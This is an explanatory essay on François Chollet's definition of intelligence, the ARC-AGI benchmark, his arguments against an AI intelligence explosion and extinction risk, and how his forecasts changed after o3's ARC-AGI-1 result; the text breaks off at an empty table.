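# François Chollet's rejection of AI extinction risk and his changing forecasts of AI capability

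## Who is François Chollet, and what does he mean by intelligence?

François Chollet (born 1989) is a French software engineer and AI researcher. In 2015 he created Keras, a free software library for building neural networks, and joined Google. The *about the authors* page from Manning, his textbook publisher, lists Netflix, Spotify, CERN and NASA among the library's users. In 2019 he published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles for testing machine reasoning, now called ARC-AGI-1. In June 2024 he and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched the ARC Prize, a competition with over $1 million in prizes for programs that do well on the test. He left Google that November and founded Ndea with Knoop. The company aims to reach human-level AI through program synthesis, an automatic search for short programs that reproduce given examples.

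Chollet is also a prominent sceptic about the dangers of AI. In 2023 he said that no AI model or technique could pose a risk of human extinction, even if you extrapolated its capabilities far into the future. Since December 2024, though, he has several times brought forward his forecast date for human-level AI. He bases his judgments of AI progress on an idea of intelligence that he set out in 2019.

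People in the field pay attention to Chollet partly because he helped build the tools of deep learning (the training of large neural networks on data) and then argued against the industry's main strategy for it. TIME's *Francois Chollet*, a profile for the magazine's 2024 list of influential people in AI, presents him as a challenger to companies that feed ever more data and computing power to their models. The other reason is his ARC-AGI test, which gives a number that could count against his views, something most AI sceptics never offer. OpenAI used ARC-AGI-1 to present its o3 model in December 2024, and the ARC Prize organisation still runs new models on the test's successors, as in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

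### Skill, and the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) used "intelligence" to mean the ability to acquire new skills, which is different from skill at a particular task. He complained that AI researchers kept measuring skill instead. They would choose a task such as chess or a video game, build a system that beat the best humans at it, and count this as a step towards general intelligence.

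In people, skill and intelligence go together. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, using abilities that are useful for many other things. A machine can reach the same skill by another route, so its skill doesn't show that it has those general abilities. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but the program was of no use outside chess and similar board games.

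Chollet describes two ways to "buy" skill without intelligence. A programmer can write the knowledge a system needs into it, or can supply so much training data that it includes a close match for every situation the system will face. His main example of the second method is OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days.

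The psychologist Raymond Cattell made a related distinction between crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skill a person already has, and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar kinds of problems. Chollet wants to measure fluid intelligence in machines.

### The measure

The 2019 paper turns the idea into a formula. In simplified form:

$$\text{intelligence} = \text{average over tasks of } \left[\text{skill} \times \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}\right]$$

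- Skill is the level of performance the system reaches on the task, weighted by how much we value the task.
- Generalisation difficulty, between 0 and 1, is how far the behaviour needed in the final test departs from the simplest behaviour that would have worked in practice. If the practice solution still works in the test, the difficulty is zero.
- Priors, also between 0 and 1, are the share of the solution that the system already contained before it started.
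- Experience is the relevant new information the system receives while practising. A slow learner that needs the same thing repeated gets charged for every repetition.

Chollet defines the last three using the lengths of computer programs. For instance, he measures a system's priors as the fraction by which the shortest program that solves the task gets shorter if it can use the system's starting state.

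A comparison from the paper shows how the formula works. Two systems go through the same practice, but one learns what it needs in the first 10 steps and the other needs all 100. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both finish with a score of 90%, both began with priors of 0.1, the generalisation difficulty is 0.6, and each step from which a system is still learning counts as 0.05 of experience. The fast learner has then used 0.5 of experience and gets 0.9 × 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.9. The slow learner has used 5 and gets 0.9 × 0.6 / (0.1 + 5), or about 0.11. An ordinary leaderboard would show a tie, but by Chollet's measure the fast learner is more than eight times as intelligent. A third program, whose author had typed in the solution, would also score 90%, but its result on Chollet's measure would be close to zero because nothing would remain for it to generalise.

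Nobody can run this formula on a real AI system, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet speaks only of approximating the measure. He offers it as a guide for research and says that other definitions may be valid too. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critique in the form of a dialogue, grants that efficient skill acquisition is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it captures everything we intuitively mean by the word. That seems right, and Chollet could accept it without giving up much. The definition would be a problem only if someone used it to settle what AI systems can do in the world, since a system that learns inefficiently may still become very capable.

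The formula also leaves out computing power. It counts information, and Chollet mentions computation, time and energy only as possible additions. Yet cost is the easiest thing for people to observe. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on his tests, found that systems with similar accuracy differ in cost efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand, and took this as support for his approach. The finding does support the general point that systems with equal scores can be very unequal, but dollars per puzzle are only a stand-in, and perhaps a poor one, for the quantity in the formula.

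Chollet holds that intelligence is always relative to some range of tasks, and that human intelligence is itself specialised. For example, people are good at finding the shortest route between points on a page but surprisingly bad at finding the longest. He therefore rejects "universal" intelligence as a goal and takes humans as the reference point. ARC Prize likewise currently defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. However, Chollet wrote in his 2019 paper that people may one day build systems that generalise better than humans do, or over a wider range of tasks, and that such systems would have intelligence beyond ours.

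### How ARC-AGI-1 works

ARC-AGI-1 is Chollet's attempt to put the definition into practice. He tried to keep priors and experience small and roughly equal for everyone, rather than calculate them, and then to measure skill. Each task has a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, in which a hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input, building the output cell by cell.

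ARC Prize's *Official Guide* gives a very simple task, with numbers standing for colours and 0 for the background:

| | Input (top row / bottom row) | Output (top row / bottom row) |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Example 2 | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Example 3 | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

A person sees from the examples that each input has one coloured cell, and that its colour fills the output, so the answer is a grid of four 8s. But the examples also fit another rule, "find the colour in the left-hand column and fill the grid with it". In the test the coloured cell is on the right, so a program using the left-column rule would find only background in that column and fail. This is a small example of generalisation difficulty, since a rule can fit all the practice cases and still fail on the next one. The test-taker gets two attempts (three in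 the original version), and only an exact match counts.

Real tasks are harder, with grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. The rule may be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to extend a diagonal line until it bounces off an obstacle. Every task follows a different rule, and Chollet kept some tasks private so that developers could not prepare answers. Solving them requires no language or facts about the world, only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, the basic understanding that children have very early. It consists of knowing that objects hold together and persist and that some things pursue goals, along with small-number arithmetic and elementary geometry.

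The test is usually described as easy for humans, which is true of humans collectively and of most individuals on most tasks. The guide cites a New York University study in which 790 of the 800 public tasks were each solved by at least one crowd worker. The average worker, however, got only 64.2% of the harder public set right.

The test also controls for experience less well than its design suggests. Developers cannot see the private tasks, but they can make similar ones, and *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of 400,000 extra ARC-like tasks that entrants could train on. Such practice should count against a system under the 2019 formula, but the leaderboard score does not account for it.

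### Why Chollet thought bigger models would not help

A large language model, like those behind ChatGPT, is a neural network trained to predict text. From about 2020 to 2024, companies improved these models mostly by scaling, which means using more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), more data and more computing power while keeping the method largely unchanged.

Chollet describes the models as stores of millions of small programs picked up from human writing, an explanation he repeats in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). A prompt retrieves a program, and the model applies it to the input. He calls this "memorize, fetch, apply". With the right training data, a model can reach any level of skill at any task. But when a task matches none of the stored programs, the model cannot combine pieces of them into a new one, and it cannot learn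 a new one because its parameters stay fixed while it works. Scaling enlarges the store. In terms of the formula, this raises skill by increasing priors and experience, without making learning more efficient. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Francois Chollet*, a June 2024 interview, he said that a bigger database does not increase a system's intelligence "one bit".

The evidence he relied on was that language models did very badly on his test. The figures he usually gives are 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, after four years of enormous growth. Chollet and colleagues report these scores from before o3:

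| System | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Direct prompting | 0% (public set) |
| Best single entry of 2020 | Brute-force program search | 20% (private set) |
| GPT-4o | Direct prompting | 5% (semi-private set), 9% (public set) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Direct prompting | 14% (semi-private set), 21% (public set) |
| GPT-4o, set up by Ryan Greenblatt | Search over thousands of Python programs per task | 43% (semi-private set), 42% (public set) |
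| MindsAI, best entry of 2024 | Further training on each task's examples | 55.5% (private set) |

Comparing 0% with 5% slightly understates the models' improvement, because the two scores come from different sets of tasks. On the public set, scores rose from 0% to 9%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 21%. These results are still poor compared with those of a 2020 program that used no language model.

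Greenblatt's result is better evidence for Chollet's view than the low scores are. GPT-4o scored 5% when asked directly. Greenblatt used the same model, with the same stored knowledge, but his system wrote candidate programs for each task, ran them on the examples and kept the ones that worked. This is a form of test-time adaptation, in which a system searches, reasons or learns while working on a particular problem. Chollet had suggested in 2019 that program synthesis might solve the test, and by late 2024 all the leading entries adapted to each task in some way.

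Chollet and colleagues also drew a much larger conclusion, that progress towards AGI had "stalled" between 2020 and early 2024. This follows only if one accepts that ARC-AGI-1 measures what matters. Someone who judged models by how much useful work they could do would describe those four years quite differently.

### What a pass would and would not prove

Chollet's organisation presents ARC-AGI as a minimum requirement for AGI. The guide calls it a "minimal test of general intelligence" that even an early AGI would necessarily pass. A system that fails is therefore probably not AGI, but one that passes may still not meet other requirements.

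There were reasons to be cautious about what a pass would show. Chollet acknowledges in the 2019 paper that nobody had shown that success on the puzzles predicts success at anything else, and that the tasks might be open to unintelligent shortcuts. The 2020 competition showed that some were. When the organisers later pooled all the entries, they found that 49% of the private tasks had been solved by at least one team, always with a variant of brute-force search. The best models now score so high on ARC-AGI-1 that it barely distinguishes between them, but *PotARCin* (2026) raises the possibility that a model may produce the right output grid without having learned the rule as a skill it can reuse in closely related problems.

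In 2019 Chollet suggested that a program with human-level results on ARC could learn, from a handful of demonstrations, a wide range of tasks that normally require human fluid intelligence, though he called this "highly speculative". A reader could reasonably have expected him to treat a solution to ARC as close to general intelligence. But by December 2024 he was insisting that ARC was not an "acid test" for AGI. He said instead that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI.

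## Why does Chollet reject AI extinction risk and an intelligence explosion?

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

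Chollet wrote on Twitter that no AI model or technique could represent an extinction risk, now or for the foreseeable future, "not even in nascent form". He added that this held even if you extrapolated capabilities far ahead with scaling laws, the formulas that predict the gains from scaling. The Algorithmic Bridge's newsletter *What You May Have Missed #30* quotes the post among reactions to the statement, so the post probably dates from the end of May 2023 or a few days later. Chollet did not name the statement. The timing and wording suggest he was answering it, but he may have had the wider argument about AI doom in mind.

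His claim about the models of 2023 doesn't conflict with the statement. Someone could believe that GPT-4 poses no risk of extinction and still sign, because the press release concerns "advanced, future AI systems". Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, called for early preparation, pointing out that the public had paid no attention to pandemics before COVID-19.

The claim about scaling is more substantial, because many people feared that larger versions of the same models would become dangerous. Chollet's denial follows from his view that scaling enlarges a model's store of memorised programs without giving it fluid intelligence. But a model without fluid intelligence might still contribute to a catastrophe if a malicious person used its stored skills, say in virology. His denial also covers this case, although nothing in his account of intelligence rules it out.

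Chollet's real disagreement with the statement is in the phrase "for the foreseeable future". If no dangerous technique will appear for as far ahead as anyone can see, making the danger a global priority does look like a mistake. But Chollet thought human-level AI needed new ideas, which are hard to foresee, and a year later he was offering prize money for them. A danger can also deserve priority without being likely, if it is bad enough. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also objected that nobody had a credible blueprint for human-level AI. He added that people would find ways to make it safe once they had a blueprint, but Chollet's post has no fallback argument of that kind.

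### The 2017 essay

Chollet had given fuller reasons in a November 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (he later changed "impossibility" to "implausibility"). An intelligence explosion is supposed to begin when people build an AI slightly better than themselves at general problem-solving. That AI would design a better one, which would design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind.

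Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early proponent of the hypothesis, answered the essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, two computer scientists with less at stake, also wrote about the essay on their blogs.

Chollet began by denying that general intelligence exists, arguing that humans and octopuses each have intelligence specialized for being what they are. He supported this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. In *Quickies*, Aaronson called the theorem trivial and Chollet's use of it "not a promising sign".

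Yudkowsky explained what goes wrong, using a coin that may be biased. A rule devised by the mathematician Laplace gives the probability that the next flip is heads, after M heads and N tails:

$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives the next flip about a two-thirds chance of heads. A rule that always gives 73% is perfect for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time and terrible for one that does so 7% of the time, whereas Laplace's rule estimates either bias from the flips. A person is more general still, and will notice when heads and tails alternate, a pattern Laplace's rule cannot detect. None of these methods helps with a perfectly random sequence, and the theorem gives such sequences the same weight as orderly ones. But the real world is full of patterns, so some minds can be much more general than others in practice.

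This seems to answer the argument from the theorem decisively. By 2019 Chollet put the point more mildly and allowed that every intelligent system has some generality. In *François Chollet*, an interview from that year on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman asked whether ability could grow exponentially within a single category of problems. Chollet thought it probably could, "to some extent". That is a large concession, because an intelligence explosion doesn't need a mind that is good at everything and might need only one that is very good at AI research.

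### Minds, environments and civilisations

Chollet also argued that the environment limits what any mind can do. A clever child raised in the jungle would not invent physics. Most people with exceptional IQs lead ordinary lives, he argued, whereas if a better brain were enough, they would solve problems that everyone else finds impossible and gain exceptional power. He told Fridman that Einstein achieved what he did because a genius met a big problem at the right time, and that he might otherwise have remained a patent clerk.

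Yudkowsky replied that people differ too little for us to learn much from this comparison. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's. You could study the cleverest chimpanzees for years without guessing that a related species would walk on the Moon. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go in three days, without using human games, and surpassed the best players.

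The point about human variation is strong. The Go example is weaker than Yudkowsky made it sound, since a program can play millions of games against itself and learn immediately who won. An AI researcher has to run experiments that take time and expensive computers, and the results may be ambiguous. Boaz Barak took a position in between. He agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely gives individuals great influence, but he thought that simulating a population of average humans, with more people running at higher speed, would speed up scientific discovery.

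Chollet next argued that intelligence lies outside the individual brain, since most of what people can do depends on language, books, computers, institutions and other people. No single human brain has designed an intelligence greater than its own. In his view, civilisation may do so over a very long time, but the resulting AI will be no more able than a single person to design its successor alone. Instead, it will contribute to the civilisation that improves AI. Mind Matters (2018) summarised his forecast as human intelligence rising linearly alongside civilisation and AI.

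The history of technology partly supports this argument. But Yudkowsky asked why an AI should face the same limits as a brain. Humans did not evolve to program computers. An AI might have a larger and faster mind than ours, with direct access to its tools, and it could read what civilisation has already written down. He added that large groups of humans cooperate badly. Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, won a game against thousands of people who coordinated online with help from four chess masters.

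Another problem with the argument from single brains is that the AI that improves AI doesn't have to work alone. A company could run a great many copies of one system, and they could divide the work as a research institute does. Yudkowsky made the same point, saying it makes little difference whether you count a hundred agents or one if together they pursue a goal coherently.

Chollet's view also allows for superhuman AI, but not for its sudden arrival. So even if every premise of the essay were true, it would count only against a fast route to dangerous AI.

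### Does self-improvement lead to steady progress?

Chollet's most important argument is empirical. He wrote that self-improving systems are everywhere: robots build better robots, empires use conquered territory to conquer more, and investors reinvest their profits. He argued that these systems don't explode, because when one part improves, another becomes the bottleneck. His main example is science, which produces better computers and instruments that help science advance. He told Fridman that science consumes exponentially growing resources yet has a "linear output". As evidence, he cited work by the physicist Michael Nielsen in which experts rated the significance of major discoveries over 100 years or more. Chollet said the resulting graph was flat in every discipline.

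Investing is an odd example for Chollet to choose, since money earning a steady 5% a year grows exponentially. Yudkowsky replied that world GDP plainly refutes the claim that such systems progress linearly. He compared Chollet's reasoning to calling a nuclear bomb familiar because other feedback loops exist, even though the important difference is how fast the loop runs. He broadly accepted that recent science had not sped up, but blamed human bureaucracy, which he didn't expect to hold back a single AI. Barak, by contrast, thought scientific progress had been accelerating, because physics helps people build computers and computers help people do physics.

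Part of this dispute is about how to measure progress. The economy can grow exponentially while experts rate each decade's discoveries as about equally significant, so whether progress counts as "linear" depends on which of the two you plot.

Aaronson found some valuable criticisms in the essay but thought it came nowhere near proving an impossibility. He called both Chollet's certainty and the futurist Ray Kurzweil's near-certainty of the opposite "wholly unwarranted". The philosopher David Thorstad has since made a more careful case in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, arguing that the hypothesis depends on growth assumptions its supporters have not justified. Good ideas get harder to find as a field matures, bottlenecks and physical limits slow growth, and large increases in computing power have often produced much smaller improvements in performance. Thorstad's position is easier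 to defend than Chollet's original title because it requires showing only that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect an explosion, not that one is impossible.

A simple model makes the disagreement clearer. It is an illustration and not Chollet's own:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = a \cdot I^{r}$$

Here I is the ability of AI systems, t is time in years, and a sets the initial speed of progress. The exponent r is the net effect of two things: more able systems do research faster, but the remaining problems get harder. If the two cancel exactly, r is 0 and progress is linear. Let I start at 1 and let a be 0.1 a year:

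| Years | r = 0 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.7 | no finite value |

With r = 2 the solution is 1/(1 − 0.1t), which goes to infinity at year 10. Nothing in the real world does that, so some bottleneck would have to lower r before then. Chollet is surely right that bottlenecks exist, but his conclusion requires them to take effect early, near human ability, and their existence doesn't show when they take effect. Yudkowsky made this point with the example of a supernova, whose heat is finite but would still kill someone in a fireproof suit.

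The two systems in the table would also be hard to tell apart in the early years, with noisy data and no agreed unit of ability. Halfway to the explosion, the exploding system has reached 2 and the linear one 1.5.

Chollet's description of science raises another difficulty for him. If output has been linear while resources grew exponentially, then the slope of the line depends on how fast resources grow. The supply of AI researchers might grow much faster than the supply of human researchers can, which would make the line steeper. Chollet wrote that brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. He guessed that progress might speed up by a factor of 50 rather than 1,000, which would still be far from a steady pace.

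### The acceleration of 2026

Nine years after the essay, OpenAI released data on how fast AI itself is improving. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, reports the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen.

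In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the effective number of options the model chooses between at each step was shrinking by 2% a year and is now shrinking by 14% a year.

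This is hard to reconcile with a roughly linear pace. The improvement came from a whole company, with its staff and data centres, and not from one AI improving itself. But Chollet can't easily use that as a defence, because his essay applied the linear pace to the whole civilisation.

The finding doesn't show that an intelligence explosion has begun, though. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then solved the problem, so two years of human research and a backlog of unused computing power took effect at the same time. In the growth model this would be a one-off rise in a, which bends the line once. An explosion requires r to be above 1, so that the line keeps getting steeper as the systems improve. A few months of data from one company aren't enough to tell which of these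 is happening.

The measurements may also be flawed. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the test sample is small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into pieces. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely.

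Pretraining loss is an incomplete measure of ability. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The nearly flat stretch before 2026 therefore hides a lot of progress.

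The case against linear progress also rests on broader measures than the loss figures. Before OpenAI published its data, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration remains open. METR's *Notes* include a July 2026 piece by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on a paper that models this question. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) considers whether progress could slow because many new training methods work well only at very large scale. He expects the effect to be small and asks AI companies to publish the data that would settle the matter. Chollet's bottlenecks may still prove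 strong enough to prevent sustained acceleration, but researchers now treat their strength as something to measure.

### The dangers Chollet does take seriously

Chollet has warned about other dangers from AI. In March 2018, after news broke that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained the data of some 50 million Facebook users, he wrote on Twitter that the loss of privacy was not the main problem. VentureBeat reported his fear that Facebook could use AI to become a "totalitarian panopticon". He wrote that the company built detailed psychological profiles of two billion people and ran large experiments in manipulating behaviour while investing heavily in AI, and added, "Personally, it really scares me." According to National Herald's *Google staffer’s Twitter appeal to not help Facebook’s scary AI research*, he asked other AI researchers to "show some conscience"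 and stay out of Facebook's research.

He set out the mechanism that month in an essay, *What worries me about AI*. A social network controls what its users see and records how they react, so an algorithm can test which posts shift a person's opinions or behaviour and adjust the feed accordingly. Chollet thought people were badly equipped to resist this, and wanted users to control the algorithms' goals. A commentary on the essay took its title from that demand, *Algorithms at your service, not you at theirs*. Chollet was working at the time for Google, which competed with Facebook for advertising money, and Nautilus compared the two companies in *Is Facebook Really Scarier Than Google?* (2018).

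The warning is consistent with his 2017 essay. Facebook's algorithms would not need to be very intelligent to have power, because they sit between two billion people and their news. But this also makes his dismissal of extinction risk harder to accept. If a fairly simple system can influence whole societies once a company puts it in the right place, a lack of fluid intelligence is a weak guarantee of safety.

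His other warning from before o3, made in May 2024 and recorded on Simon Willison's blog, was more modest. He predicted that using language models to generate 100 times as many low-quality papers would slow science down. This is the bottleneck argument again, since research isn't limited by a lack of text.

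## What did o3's result of December 2024 change in his view?

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, which had scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 using enormous computing power. GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year. Chollet called the result a breakthrough, and others asked whether it had proved him wrong. The answer depends on what he had predicted, and he had made several public predictions in the previous six months.

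### What Chollet had said beforehand

In the June 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether a language model might reach 80% on the test within a year. Chollet was "pretty skeptical" but didn't rule it out. He said he would want to know how the model had done it, because a company could train on millions of similar puzzles and get a high score from memory. Patel later asked whether 80% would mean we were on track for AGI. "Quite possibly, yes," said Chollet, though he wanted the model not to have been trained in anticipation of the test.

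Patel also said that friends of his expected AGI within a couple of years. They agreed that scaling alone wasn't enough, but thought it would be fairly straightforward to reward a large language model for lines of reasoning that ended in correct answers. Chollet called this an empirical question. He guessed that deliberate, step-by-step thinking was "the very hard and unobvious part" and that memory was easy.

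He added that OpenAI had probably set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. He said it had caused the leading laboratories to stop publishing their research, and that the hype about its language models had drawn people and money away from other ideas. In a talk that August, summarised in *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, he argued that some of the models' apparent progress came from human annotators patching individual weaknesses.

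In October he explained why he thought program search guided by a neural network would work. The main problem with program search, according to Knoop and Chollet (2024) in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, is that the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. If a system has 100 basic operations and the solution takes five of them in sequence, there are 100⁵, or ten billion, candidates. If a neural network could narrow each step to the five most promising operations, only 3,125 would remain, and an ordinary program could check them all against the examples. Chollet compared this to chess, where a player uses intuition to pick out a few moves worth calculating.

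He predicted that someone would beat the test this way "within a few years". He thought pure deep learning would not succeed, because it was inherently unable to handle novelty. Knoop predicted that the solution would come from an outsider, not from a commercial laboratory training massive models. He also said that o1, the "reasoning" model OpenAI had previewed in September, could not beat the test.

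### What o3 scored

ARC Prize tested o3 on the 400 public evaluation tasks and on 100 semi-private ones, which are unpublished but are given to companies' models during testing. OpenAI had trained the model on about 300 tasks, 75% of a separate public training set. For each test task, o3 produced either 6 or 1,024 attempts. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) understood the procedure to be a vote in which the most common answer was chosen.

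| | 6 attempts per task | 1,024 attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the semi-private set | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Score on the public set | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Text generated, semi-private set | 33.5 million tokens | 5.7 billion tokens |
| Time per semi-private task | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Latest cost estimate per semi-private task | $27 | $4,560 |

(Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.)

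The larger run used about 172 times as much computing power and scored 11.8 percentage points higher on the semi-private set. This cut the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5%, and errors on the public set also fell by about half. But the larger semi-private run cost about $453,000 more and solved about 12 more puzzles, or about $38,000 for each additional puzzle, compared with the roughly $5 a task that ARC Prize had paid people.

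These costs are estimates, and ARC Prize has revised them twice. The first figures were $20 a task for the smaller semi-private run and, as Simon Willison's blog recorded, $6,677 for the smaller public run. Both match o1's price of $60 per million tokens. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, a more expensive model. One entry in its table still seems to use that price. That entry implies about $600 per million tokens, which would put the larger run at about $34,000 a task. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched again, to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens.

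The choice of token price affects whether the 75.7% result was eligible for the public leaderboard, which capped spending at $10,000 for all 500 tasks. The smaller runs used about 145 million tokens in total, which comes to $8,700 at the original price and $11,600 at the latest one.

### How Chollet reacted

Chollet wrote ARC Prize's announcement, in which he called o3 a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities", meaning a sudden jump from the earlier trend. "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3," he wrote. He said the model could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, and that it arguably approached human-level performance on this kind of puzzle. He expected the cost to fall, and told readers to plan for such abilities to compete with human work before long.

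This was a large concession. In June he had said he would change his mind about language models if he saw many cases of a model adapting on the fly to something truly new. After o3's result, he wrote that it fixed "the fundamental limitation" of language models, their inability to recombine what they know while working on a problem.

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought, a series of steps in ordinary language, before it answers. OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked, but Chollet conjectured that it searched through many possible chains, treating each as a program for solving the task, while a second model judged which looked promising. He compared this to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that explores branching sequences of moves in board games. If he was right, o3 was a version of what he had proposed in October, a neural network guiding a search for programs.

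He thought o3 differed from his own proposal in two ways. A computer can run a Python program and check its output against the examples, but another model has to judge a program written in English, as o3's were, and it may judge badly when the task is unfamiliar. He also believed that o3 depended on examples of reasoning from human experts, whereas AlphaZero had learned by playing against itself.

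Chollet denied that o3 was AGI. It still failed some very easy tasks, including about 9% of the public set even with the larger budget. Early tests suggested that o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, the next version of his test, while a smart person could score over 95% without training. People could still devise puzzles that were easy for humans and hard for AI. By his criterion, AGI would arrive only when that became "simply impossible".

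A charge that he moved the goalposts after o3's result would be mostly unfounded, because he had said in June that even a legitimate solution would probably not be AGI in itself, and ARC-AGI-2 had been in development since 2022. His criterion does have a weakness, though. It concerns the tasks that AI still fails, so a system could do most people's jobs better than they can and still not count as AGI because it failed a few odd puzzles.

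On 6 January 2025 he played down the result in a post that Willison (2025) reproduces. He wrote that ARC-AGI-1 was the most basic test of fluid intelligence possible, and that passing it showed "non-zero fluid intelligence" but indicated rather little about how intelligent the system was or how close it came to a human. This doesn't contradict the announcement, but his emphasis had changed a lot in 17 days. In June 2024 he had expected a solution trained only on basic knowledge to be "a huge milestone on the way to AGI".

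A pass may not prove even that much. Brute-force programs had solved nearly half of the private tasks in 2020, and Chollet noted in his announcement that a large ensemble of low-compute competition entries could now reach 81% on the private set. Mitchell asked whether o3 had learned the abstract ideas behind the puzzles. She cited a neural network that played the video game Breakout very well until researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. It had apparently learned which actions to take for which patterns of pixels, without any concept of a paddle. She wanted to see o3 tested on variants of the tasks it had solved, and on the same concepts outside the grids.

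### Did o3 refute him?

The case against Chollet is that a language model did what he had doubted language models could do, once OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, made part of this case in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024). Chollet had explained the tens of millions of tokens per task by the enormous number of paths o3 had to search. Lambert pointed out that the total covers 1,024 attempts, so each attempt was about 55,000 tokens long, which one language model can write in a single pass. The figures could be explained without a tree search or a second model to guide it. He thought the simplest explanation was that OpenAI had scaled up the method it used for o1.

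Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, gave a similar account. He said that the o-series models were still "just" large language models, and attributed o3's improvement over o1 to more reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* explains that the method works especially well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. OpenAI has an interest in presenting its method as simple and scalable, but its staff knew how they had built the model, while Chollet was guessing.

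If McAleese was right that the important change was in the training, and that more of it produced a better model, then Chollet was wrong to say that o3 "proves that architecture is everything". Chollet's belief that o3 relied on human experts' reasoning also fits poorly with McAleese's comparison to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which improved by playing simulated games.

The strongest evidence against him, though, is his exchange with Patel about reasoning. Patel's friends had described roughly what OpenAI went on to do. Chollet thought it would be very hard, but OpenAI previewed o1 three months later and o3 three months after that. Knoop was also wrong, because the first system to pass 85% came from the kind of laboratory he had ruled out.

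Chollet's defence is that o3 succeeded through test-time adaptation after scaling had failed. "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results," he wrote. The scores that Interconnects quotes from Knoop support him:

| OpenAI model (all from 2024) | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|
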